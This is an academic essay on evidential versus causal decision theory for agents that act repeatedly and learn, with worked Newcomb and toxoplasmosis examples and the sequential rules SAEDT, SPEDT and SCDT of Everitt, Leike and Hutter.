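# Evidential decision theory for agents that act repeatedly and learn

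## Evidential and causal choice, made once and made repeatedly

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding the products, and taking the act with the highest sum. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. The agent therefore picks the act it would most like to learn it had performed. Causal decision theory, which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and others developed, uses the probability that the outcome would follow if the act were imposed on the situation. The two sums agree for most everyday decisions, but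 they differ when a fact the agent cannot see influences both what it does and what it gets.

Philosophers developed evidential and causal decision theory for a single choice. These single-choice versions leave open questions about agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results, but any sequential theory starts from their parts.

### One choice

A small model is enough to state both rules. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use three variables. The hidden state s is a fact that the agent cannot observe when it decides. The action is a. The percept e is what the agent observes afterwards, and it carries a utility u(e). The hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and the action influences the percept. If one draws this as a graph with three nodes, arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e,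 and the joint probability splits into three factors:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor is unusual because it is a probability for the agent's own behaviour given a fact about the world, so the agent appears inside its own model. Leonard Savage's older theory has no such factor. It starts with a distribution over outcomes for each act, so the question of how to derive one does not arise. With the middle factor, the agent has to derive that distribution, and there are two ways to do so.

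One way is to condition. The agent supposes that it has learned that it does a, discards every case in which it does something else, and rescales what remains. By Bayes' rule the probability of the hidden state becomes P(s | a) = P(s) P(a | s) / P(a). This gives the evidential rule, which is to choose the action with the highest value of

Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

The other way is to intervene. Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(a), stands for setting the action from outside, as an experimenter sets a dial. The arrow from s to a then no longer matters, so one deletes the factor P(a | s) and leaves the rest of the model alone. The hidden state keeps the probability it had before. The causal rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

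Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(s) P(e | s, a)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden state. The evidential rule uses P(s | a) and the causal rule uses P(s). If the action is equally likely under every hidden state, these weights are equal and the rules agree. Defenders of the causal rule say that an action under the agent's direct control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action cannot affect. Defenders of the evidential rule reply that an action that is more likely under some hidden states than others carries information about them, whatever the causal relation. Conditioning requires only the joint probabilities, while the do-operator requires a causal graph that someone has to specify.

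Both rules, as set up here, require the agent to be unsure what it will do, because it cannot condition on an action to which it gives probability zero. Leike and Everitt give another reason in the paper's code notebook: an agent that knew which action it would take could decide to take a different one, which would make the model inconsistent.

### Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem

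Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and its content is the hidden state. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take one box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take two. Everitt and colleagues give "full" and "empty" a prior probability of one half each and the predictor an error rate of 1%, so an agent facing a full box takes one box with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

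| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

The paper misprints the last figure as 500,500. The notebook has the correct 501,000, and the recommendation is the same either way.

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. The causal agent prefers two boxes whatever its prior, because they contain $1,000 more than one regardless of what the predictor did. The evidential agent prefers one box whenever the predictor's error rate is below 49.95%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than guessing. Everitt and colleagues use this to argue that the structure is fairly common, because employers try to predict whether an employee will prove trustworthy,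 or spouses whether a partner will be faithful, and a slightly informative prediction is enough if the stakes are high. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

The toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure, but here intuition tends to favour the causal agent. (Older literature calls it the smoking lesion problem, which is confusing because smoking does cause lung cancer.) A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents are infected. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2.

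Given petting, the probability of infection is 0.8, so the evidential value of petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7. Given restraint, the probability is 0.2, so the value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. The evidential agent therefore leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent keeps the probability of infection at one half in both sums and gets −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets. Here too, a weak link between infection and petting is enough to make the two agents disagree. With the prior at one half, the evidential agent would be indifferent if the probability of petting were 0.55 for infected agents and 0.45 for uninfected ones, and any stronger link would make it refrain (own calculation).

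Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by whether an agent that follows them wins. They count one-boxing and petting as the winning moves, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer. But if one compares agents by what they did, using the model's own probabilities, those who refrained are better off than those who petted, just as one-boxers are richer than two-boxers. Petting wins only if one compares whole decision rules. In a population of evidential agents, nobody pets and half are still infected, for an average of −5, while a population of causal agents averages −4 (own calculation). In such populations, however, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 no longer apply to anyone. An evidential agent that knew it would refrain whether infected or not would learn nothing about its health from refraining. The case against the evidential rule therefore depends on where the agent got its probabilities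 for its own behaviour, and an agent that learns may well revise those.

### Many choices

The vocabulary for repeated choice comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe the interaction between agent and environment as a game in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns a percept, and the cycle repeats. The history h is the record so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂… A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including histories that will never occur. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its percepts are camera and sensor readings together with a reward, and its history is everything it has received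 and emitted.

An environment, in this setting, is a function ν that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. The value of a policy after a history is the expected sum of the utilities still to come if the agent follows that policy from there on. To keep the sum finite one can discount later utilities or give the agent a fixed lifetime. With a fixed lifetime, and with a standing for the action that the policy prescribes after h, the value function obeys

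V(h) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

where hae is the history extended by one action and one percept, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. One computes it backwards from the last step. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest value at every step, which means that the value of an action today already assumes the best choices tomorrow. If the agent discounts consistently, then on reaching tomorrow it will still want to do what it planned. Leike points this out for agents that are learning as well as for those that know their environment.

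The agent learns by using a Bayesian mixture. It starts with a list of possible environments and a positive weight for each, and predicts the next percept by the weighted average of their predictions. After the percept arrives, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then divides by the weighted average of these probabilities. Suppose a lever pays out with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, and both have weight one half. After one payout, the weight of the first environment rises to 0.75 (own example). Only the payout changes the weights, not the act of pulling the lever.

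AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is this agent with the longest natural list of hypotheses in the theory of computation, namely all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets weight 2 to the power −K, so simpler environments count for more, and AIXI plans optimally under the resulting mixture. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a standard for ideal learning and planning with unlimited computation.

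A classic theorem guarantees that such an agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities for the policy it follows, provided that the process that actually generates its history is among its hypotheses, with positive weight. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The theorem does not cover what would have happened under other policies. Leike stresses that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes, and may go on underrating an action it never tries.

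The condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other learners. Leike's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3/4, mutual defection gives each 1/4, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. Each player considers only opponents that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other side defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. One of these opponents never defects first. The best policy against any mixture of such opponents is also of this kind, so each player has a grain of truth about the other, and the two settle into permanent cooperation or, after some finite time, permanent defection. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer among those they consider, and the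 guarantee no longer holds.

AIXI has this trouble on a grand scale. Its hypotheses are all approximable from below but AIXI itself is not, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the worlds it considers. (Later authors repaired this with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets programs predict other programs that use the same device.)

### Outside the environment and inside it

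AIXI never has to choose between the evidential and causal rules, because its environments take the action as an input and return percept probabilities. They assign no probability to the action itself, so there is no factor P(a | s) for the do-operator to delete. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is computing him.

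To pose Newcomb's problem to such an agent, the modeller must specify the probability of finding the million given each action. The agent takes one box if the modeller enters 0.99 for one box and 0.01 for two, and takes both if the modeller enters 0.5 for each. The modeller therefore has to take a side in the dispute between evidential and causal choice before the agent starts to plan.

An agent that is part of its environment cannot leave the decision to someone else in this way, because its actions have causes in the same world that produces its percepts. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures online may be a means of procrastinating and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. A software agent's actions can be linked much more closely to its environment, since another program may have read the agent's source code or may be a copy of the agent.

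*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows where the choice between evidential and causal reasoning arises. Its agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An action therefore shifts the weights on these hypotheses, just as a percept does. Hypotheses that made the action likely gain weight, and those that made it unlikely lose weight. To plan, the agent needs percept probabilities for each action it might take, and it has to derive them from a joint distribution over actions and percepts, which is all its model supplies. If it conditions on the action, it takes the shift in weights into account and reasons evidentially. If it uses the do-operator, it ignores the shift when choosing and reasons causally. As in the toxoplasmosis problem, the question is whether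 to treat an action as evidence about something it does not cause, in this case which universe the agent is in.

Repetition raises two further questions. The first is whether an agent should treat its future actions as evidence now. Suppose the kitten will arrive tomorrow. An evidential agent that intends to leave it alone might treat that intention as evidence today that the kitten is healthy, or it might wait until the kitten arrives. Everitt and colleagues build a separate evidential theory on each answer. For a causal agent, the two answers are equivalent, because an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state, regardless of when it takes place.

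The other question is whether the agent plans its later actions or predicts them. AIXI plans them all. Self-AIXI, a variant that learns a model of its own policy, plans only one step ahead, as Wyeth and Hutter note, and uses the model to predict its later actions. The difference can matter even without hidden state. For example, going left might pay 6 and end the task, while going right pays nothing at first and then offers a choice between 10 and 0 (own example). A planner values going right at 10, because it will take the 10. An agent that predicts a 50% chance of taking the 10 values going right at 5, so it goes left and gets no chance to find out that it would have taken the 10.

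## Three rules for a sequence of choices

At a 2015 conference on algorithmic decision theory, Everitt and colleagues presented two evidential rules and one causal rule for sequences of choices. The evidential rules differ in when a future action starts to count as evidence. Under sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent treats only its next action as evidence about the next percept. Under sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it treats its whole remaining policy as evidence. Under the causal rule, sequential causal decision theory (SCDT), it treats its next action as an intervention. All three rules use the same model of the world and add up utility in the same way, so they differ only in how the agent predicts its next percept.

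### The environment model

The environment model μ extends the one-shot model by letting a single hidden state influence every action and every percept. For an agent that acts twice, it is a product of five factors:

μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂) = μ(s) × μ(a₁ | s) × μ(e₁ | s, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁) × μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

Each further step adds one factor for the action and one for the percept. The hidden state s is set before the first action and never changes, and the agent learns about it only from the history. Any probability distribution over these variables can be factored this way, whatever the causal relations between them. Everitt and colleagues therefore also require the factors to follow the causal order, which the do-operator needs. Arrows run from s to every action and percept, and from each action and percept to all later ones.

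The factors for a₁ and a₂ are the agent's beliefs about its own actions. Leike and Everitt describe them as partial information about the agent or, where there are several agents, as what the others believe about it. The actions the agent takes need not have a high probability in the model. The agent's real policy is deterministic, so it does not match a model that spreads probability over all the actions. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate wherever accuracy matters to the agent, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modelling. This is a large assumption, because the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 in the toxoplasmosis problem do not fit an agent that never pets kittens.

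They also require the model to be action-positive. If a history h has positive probability under a hidden state s, then every action must have positive probability after h under s:

μ(h | s) > 0 implies μ(a | s, h) > 0 for every action a

As in the one-shot model, this is required because the agent cannot condition on an action with probability zero. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's error rate can therefore be arbitrarily small but not zero. While the opaque box is closed, the calculation would still work with an infallible predictor, since each action would have an overall probability of one half. But if the agent had already learned that the box was empty, one-boxing would have probability zero and the agent could not evaluate it (own example). The requirement prevents this because it applies to each hidden state separately.

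Meulemans and colleagues need a similar condition for their agent, which learns its model. They call it a grain of uncertainty and impose it on the weighted average of the agent's hypotheses, not on each one. Including one hypothesis under which all actions and percepts are uniformly random is enough to satisfy it.

### Lifetimes and time consistency

Everitt and colleagues fix a lifetime of m steps to keep the sum of utilities finite. The agent values only the total utility of its percepts up to step m. SPEDT also needs the finite lifetime because it conditions on the agent matching a given policy at every step, and the probability of this usually shrinks as the steps accumulate. If the agent matches the policy with probability 0.9 at each step, the probability that it matches at all of 100 steps is about 0.00003 (own calculation). Over an infinite future the probability is typically zero,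 so the agent cannot condition on following the policy.

A fixed lifetime also prevents the agent from changing its plans merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, studied agents that may weight future rewards differently at different ages. Many people, for example, prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. Lattimore and Hutter call a system of weights time consistent if the best policy doesn't depend on the agent's age. More exactly, for any two steps k and j, the policies that are best by the weights of each step must prescribe the same action in every environment, after every history that reaches both steps.

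They prove that a system of weights has this property exactly when the weights the agent uses at any later step are its original weights multiplied by a constant. An agent with a fixed lifetime has the property because, at every age, it gives weight one to each step up to the end and zero to each step after it. An agent that always looks two steps ahead does not have it. In their example, such an agent can collect a single reward, which grows with delay and is worth 2/3 at the second step and 3/4 at the third. At the first step it plans to wait once and take the 2/3. At the second step it also considers the third, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter point out that fixed lifetimes have drawbacks too, since one has to know the length in advance and cannot ask how the agent behaves in the long run.

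Constant weights are not sufficient for an agent that treats its actions as evidence, because it may also drop a plan when its beliefs change. Everitt and colleagues therefore define consistency for policies as well. Let V(ha) be the value of taking action a after history h and following the policy π from then on. The policy is optimal and time consistent if

π(h) = argmaxₐ V(ha)

for every history h within the lifetime, including histories that the policy itself would never produce. One finds such a policy by working backwards from the last step, as an ordinary planner does, and holding the later choices fixed at each step.

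This requirement matters most for SPEDT. Under SAEDT and SCDT, the forecast of the next percept depends only on the history and the next action, so working backwards also finds a policy with the highest possible value at the outset. Under SPEDT, the forecast also depends on the rest of the policy, so a policy can have the highest value at the outset even though the agent would depart from it later (own observation). One example is an agent that may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing.

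### The three value functions

In what follows, h is the history before step t, V(h) is short for the value of h followed by the action that π prescribes there, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. The value functions are

SAEDT: V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

SPEDT: V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha, Πₜ₊₁) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

SCDT: V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

The SAEDT agent predicts the next percept from the history and the action it is about to take. The SPEDT agent also takes into account that it will follow its policy for the rest of its life. The SCDT agent uses the history as evidence but treats the new action as set from outside. Everitt and colleagues summarize the two evidential rules as "what I do next" (SAEDT) and "the kind of agent I am" (SPEDT).

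Πₜ is the event that the history follows the policy π from step t to the end of the lifetime, step m. It contains a history a₁e₁a₂e₂… if, at every step i from t to m, aᵢ is the action that π prescribes given the history before step i. V(ha) already includes the action at step t, so the SPEDT formula uses Πₜ₊₁. Action-positivity and the finite lifetime together guarantee that this event has positive probability.

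Agreement depends only on the history that actually occurs. A history in which no kitten appears agrees with both the policy of petting no kittens and the policy of petting all of them. The event that the history agrees with a policy is therefore weaker than the event that the agent is disposed to follow it, and this difference causes a problem in the case of the parasite and the doctor.

Multiplying the successive forecasts together shows that the SPEDT value of a policy is the expected total utility given that the history agrees with the policy throughout (own derivation). The SAEDT value has no such interpretation in general. Meulemans and colleagues use an action-evidential rule for their agent. To build the corresponding distribution, they keep the model's conditional probabilities for percepts and replace its probabilities for actions with the policy being evaluated. Wyeth and Hutter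 say that a rule of this type is arguably short-sighted, since the agent plans its future decisions but does not condition on them.

A two-day version of the toxoplasmosis problem shows how the forecasts differ (own example). The infection rate and the utilities are as before. On the first day the agent makes no decision and receives the result of a blood test, which is positive with probability 0.9 if the agent is infected and 0.1 if it is healthy. On the second day it meets a kitten. The probabilities of petting are also as before, whatever the test result. Both evidential agents leave the kitten alone after either result, and the SCDT agent pets it.

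| Theory | Probability of a positive test, on day one | Probability of infection after a positive test, given restraint on day two |
|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SPEDT | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| SCDT | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The SPEDT agent counts its restraint tomorrow as evidence today, which lowers its probability of infection to 0.2 and its probability of a positive test to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The SAEDT agent does not use this evidence until the kitten arrives. The two agree on the second day because SPEDT has no later action to count. In general, SAEDT and SPEDT coincide at the last step, when t = m. The paper gives the condition as m = t + 1, which must be a slip, because the two theories disagree at the first step of its own two-step example.

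### Why the causal theory does not split

One could try to build a causal counterpart of SPEDT, in which the agent intervenes on its whole remaining policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent would predict the next percept exactly as an SCDT agent does. Two steps are enough to see why. Setting both actions from outside deletes their factors from the model. The probability of the first percept is then

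Σₛ μ(s) × μ(e₁ | s, a₁) × [Σₑ₂ μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions that the policy prescribes. The sum in brackets runs over every possible second percept, so it equals 1. What remains is the forecast for an intervention on the first action alone. With a longer lifetime the last percept drops out first, then the one before it, and so on back to the next percept. If the agent already has a history h, one writes μ(s | h) in place of μ(s), and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

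Conditioning on the policy leaves the factors for the actions in place. The probability of the first percept is then proportional to

Σₛ μ(s) × μ(a₁ | s) × μ(e₁ | s, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s, a₁e₁)

Here too the second percept has dropped out, but the factor for the second action remains. It can vary with the hidden state and the first percept, so it changes the forecast. The only difference between the two agents is that the SPEDT agent includes this factor at the first step and the SAEDT agent leaves it out. An intervention removes the factor in either case, so Everitt and colleagues arrive at two evidential theories but only one causal theory.

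The proof relies on a graph that has no node for the policy. Intervening on the policy means setting each action in turn, and no arrow leads from an action back to the hidden state. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a node for the policy, with arrows to the action and to whatever depends on the agent's disposition, such as a prediction. The paper covers only single decisions, but Newcomb's problem shows the difference this node makes. An agent that intervenes on its action takes both boxes, while an agent that intervenes on its policy also changes the prediction, so it takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues call the second agent's rule updateless causal decision theory, where "updateless" means that the agent evaluates its policy without first conditioning on what it has observed.

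If the graph has a node for the policy, a causal theorist can therefore have more than one extension too. The 2015 result holds for agents whose disposition is part of the hidden state, where no choice can affect it. This assumption fits the toxoplasmosis problem, because choosing a policy does not remove the parasite. It is harder to defend for a program that chooses its policy before a predictor examines it.

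The equality also covers only the next percept, and SCDT behaves oddly over several steps. An SCDT agent treats an action as an intervention at the moment of choice. Once the action is part of the history, the agent counts it as evidence in its belief μ(s | h), and it already uses these later beliefs when it plans. Suppose the kitten comes on the first day and any illness appears only on the second (own example). The agent will assign probability 0.8 to being infected after petting and 0.2 after refraining. The SCDT formula therefore values petting at 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 and refraining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The evidential rule gave the same values in the one-shot problem. The SCDT agent leaves the kitten alone, although the one-shot causal agent pets it and the two problems differ only in when the illness appears. The paper's examples do not reveal this, because the first action in each of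 them is equally likely under every hidden state.

One could avoid this result by treating the whole plan as a single intervention and keeping the probability of infection at one half throughout. Petting is then worth −4 and refraining −5, as in the one-shot problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe such a causal agent as an alternative to their own. It updates its beliefs on percepts but never on its actions. The drawback is that it must always ignore its past actions, even when they are informative.

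An agent could compromise between the two by planning with interventions and counting its actions as evidence once they are over, but it would then fail to keep its plans. Suppose it can take a cure on the second day at a loss of 6 units of utility. On the first day, the agent expects to lose 5 units to the parasite, so it plans to pet the kitten and decline the cure. On the second day, having petted the kitten, it expects to lose 8 units and takes the cure (own calculation). Under SCDT, the agent avoids such reversals because it anticipates its later beliefs, but it then reasons evidentially about any effect that arrives late.

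### Where the modeller puts the uncertainty

Everitt and colleagues expand each forecast over the hidden state:

SAEDT: μ(e | ha) = Σₛ μ(s | ha) × μ(e | s, ha)

SCDT: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) × μ(e | s, ha)

SPEDT: μ(e | ha, Πₜ₊₁) = Σₛ μ(s | ha, Πₜ₊₁) × μ(e | s, ha, Πₜ₊₁)

The last factor is the same for SAEDT and SCDT. Given the same history, the two agents agree about which percepts each hidden state s would produce. They differ only in how probable they consider each hidden state, because only the SAEDT agent includes the new action in its evidence about s. If only one hidden state is possible, their forecasts are equal. SPEDT can still differ from both, because later actions may depend on the next percept. The rest of the policy can therefore be evidence about that percept even for an agent that knows s.

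This has an awkward consequence for anyone who builds a model. From any model μ one can construct a second model μ′ with a single hidden state s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the original states:

μ′(s₀, h) = Σₛ μ(s, h)

Uncertainty about a hidden fact becomes chance in the percepts. The probability of each history stays the same, as do the probabilities of the next action given a history and of the next percept given a history and an action. SAEDT and SPEDT use only these probabilities, so their recommendations don't change. There is now only one hidden state, so SCDT coincides with SAEDT, and its recommendations change in every problem where the two used to disagree.

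In Newcomb's problem, merging "full" and "empty" produces a model in which the agent gets $1 million with probability 0.99 if it one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. The model has no hidden state to explain this connection, so intervening on the action doesn't change these probabilities. Under SCDT, one box is worth $990,000 and two boxes are worth $11,000, so the causal agent takes one box (own calculation). In the merged toxoplasmosis problem, the causal agent refuses to pet the kitten.

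A causal theorist can reasonably reply that SCDT should give a different answer for the merged graph, because the modeller has supplied different causal facts. In that graph, only the arrow from the action to the million could account for the correlation, so the graph represents the choice as a cause of the money. That is false in the story, where the predictor filled the box beforehand.

It is hard to know which facts to supply. Records of what agents did and what they received cannot distinguish the two models, because both give every history the same probability. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could provide the probabilities causal decision theory needs. The agent finds others similar enough to itself, assigns each an action at random, hides the assignments from any predictor, and records what happens. An evidential agent needs only to observe what similar agents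 do and what happens to them. Few agents can run a randomised experiment on their own situation, and without one the causal agent depends on its modeller's judgement. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must decide what to put in the hidden state and what to attribute to chance, and that a general principle for doing so was still an open question.

Meulemans and colleagues make a related point. One could replace their agent with an ordinary planner that is certain of a single environment, where the probability of each percept is the original agent's conditional probability for it. The two would behave identically. They object that this replacement hides a real difference, because the planner has no uncertainty about which environment it is in. The difference matters in practice for agents that use their uncertainty to decide what to explore. Such an agent might draw one hypothesis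 at random according to its current weights and act for a while as if it were true. The planner can't explore this way because it has only one hypothesis.

### What the construction leaves out

In the 2015 theories, the agent is given its model at the start. It can learn about the hidden state s from each percept and each completed action, but it cannot discover that the model itself is wrong. For example, it cannot revise the probabilities that infected and healthy agents pet kittens after observing what similar agents do. Everitt and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by assuming an accurate model.

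The SAEDT formulas apply unchanged to a learned model if s ranges over candidate descriptions of the world, each with its own probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts, and μ(s) gives the agent's initial weights. Meulemans and colleagues in effect use this approach. They leave SPEDT aside because they consider it hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current prediction models. Their agent also has no final step, so the event that its actions agree with its whole future policy would typically have probability zero.

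Everitt and colleagues also admit that their agents do not model the environment as containing themselves, and that the causal graphs leave out logical links. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that runs the agent's own source code. The opponent defects if and only if the agent defects, but neither choice causes the other, so the graph has no arrow between them.

The omission harms the causal agent more than the evidential one. MacDermott and colleagues draw the shared source code as a common cause of both players' policies. On that graph, an evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate, while a causal agent defects. To make an intervening agent cooperate, they have to add an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's policy, which represents a logical consequence instead of a physical effect. They concede that nobody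 yet knows, even in principle, how an agent would find out where such arrows belong.

The hidden state s of the 2015 model could represent the shared code, and the evidential rules would then account for the correlation between the agent and its twin. But the correlation could not be perfect, as it is with an exact copy, because action-positivity requires every action to be possible under every hidden state. The agent might cooperate even when s is a program that defects, and its twin, whose move depends on s, would then defect against it (own observation).

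## Newcomb's problem with a contract or a look into the box

Everitt and colleagues add a first step to Newcomb's problem. In one version the agent may sign a contract that penalises two-boxing, and in the other it may look into the opaque box. The payoffs, the even odds of a full box and the predictor's 1% error rate stay the same. The agent is as likely to sign or look when the box is full as when it is empty, so the choice to do so is not by itself evidence of what the box contains.

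### The contract

Signing the contract costs $300,000. It fixes the prediction at one-boxing, so the opaque box will hold the million, and it commits the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Before the fee, a signer therefore gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 − $2,000 = $999,000 by taking both. All three theories give these values, because a signer has no uncertainty about the box. An agent that refuses faces the original problem. The last column of the table shows the SCDT values if the offer comes only after the predictor has filled the box (own calculation).

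| Policy | SAEDT and SPEDT | SCDT, contract before prediction | SCDT, contract after prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 199,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 | 501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse the contract and take one box. They would one-box anyway, so the contract only protects them from the predictor's 1% error, and they would pay at most $10,000 for that (own calculation). The SCDT agent signs and then takes one box. Signing raises its probability of a full box from one half to one, which is worth $500,000, but gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so it would pay up to $499,000 for the contract (own calculation).

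The penalty hardly affects the price. Without it, a signer would take both boxes and end up with $701,000. But the penalty is necessary to the story because it gives the predictor a reason to expect one-boxing. An agent that would lose $2,000 by taking an extra $1,000 will take only one box.

Leike and Everitt note that the SCDT agent signs only if the contract comes before the prediction. This is because a later contract cannot change what is in the box. If the agent signs late and takes one box, it gets the million with probability one half, which is worth $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000 after the fee. Signing late and taking both boxes is worth half of $999,000 plus half of −$1,000, less the fee, or $199,000. Refusing to sign and taking both is worth $501,000. Whatever the probability of a full box, signing late and taking one box is worth $301,000 less than refusing and taking both. Even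 if the late contract were free, the SCDT agent would lose $1,000 by signing it (own calculation).

Whether an SCDT agent signs the early contract does depend on p, the probability that the box is full. An agent that refuses expects $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it signs only if p is below 0.699. The model sets p at one half, although the agent knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor is nearly always right. An agent that used this knowledge would put p at about 0.01 and pay up to $989,000 to sign (own calculation). The causal agent in the paper therefore undervalues the contract.

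### The look

In the other version, looking is free and reveals whether the opaque box is full. The agent has six possible policies, because if it looks, its choice can depend on what it sees.

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box whatever it shows | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both whatever it shows | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
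| Look, take one box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The SCDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking. Not looking and then taking one box is optimal for both evidential agents. It is the only optimal policy for SAEDT, but under SPEDT, looking and then one-boxing has the same value of 990,000.

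The tie comes from the way SPEDT forecasts the first percept. An agent that plans to one-box whatever it sees counts the plan as evidence about what it will see. The probability of finding a full box, given that the agent looks and then one-boxes, is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Once the agent has looked, its choice carries no further news about the box. If the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,001,000. If it is empty, the values are 0 and 1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, so the plan fails the requirement of time consistency. Looking and then two-boxing is the only plan with a look that survives.

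The two policies in the middle of the table have equal values for a different reason. Whatever the predictor predicted, it is right about an agent that takes one box only if the box is full, and wrong about an agent that takes one box only if the box is empty. Neither policy favours a full box over an empty one or the reverse, so the two remain equally likely under all three theories.

Both evidential agents know that they would two-box after looking into the box, so they would pay not to look. The SAEDT agent would pay up to 990,000 − 501,000 = 489,000 dollars and the SPEDT agent up to 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000 dollars (own calculation). Each would be paying to prevent a choice that it would consider correct at the time, not to avoid learning something harmful in the usual sense.

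The two prices differ because the agents disagree about what a look would show. The SAEDT agent expects a full box with probability one half, since the decision to look is not evidence about the box's contents. The SPEDT agent also considers that it will two-box afterwards, so it expects a full box with probability 0.01. If the predictor foresees 99% of final choices, the SPEDT forecast is better. If 1,000 SAEDT agents were made to look, about 990 would find the opaque box empty, and all would take both boxes. They would receive $11,000 on average, although they had expected $501,000 (own calculation). The SAEDT forecast of one half averages over agents that will one-box after looking and agents that will not, even though the SAEDT agent already knows which kind it is.

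### Foreseeing a choice and binding it

Under all three theories, the agent plans by working backwards, so it treats its later choice as a fact to predict. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. In *Dynamic Decision Theory*, Steele contrasts it with resolute choice, in which the agent considers the past as well as the future and carries out its plan because it adopted that plan earlier.

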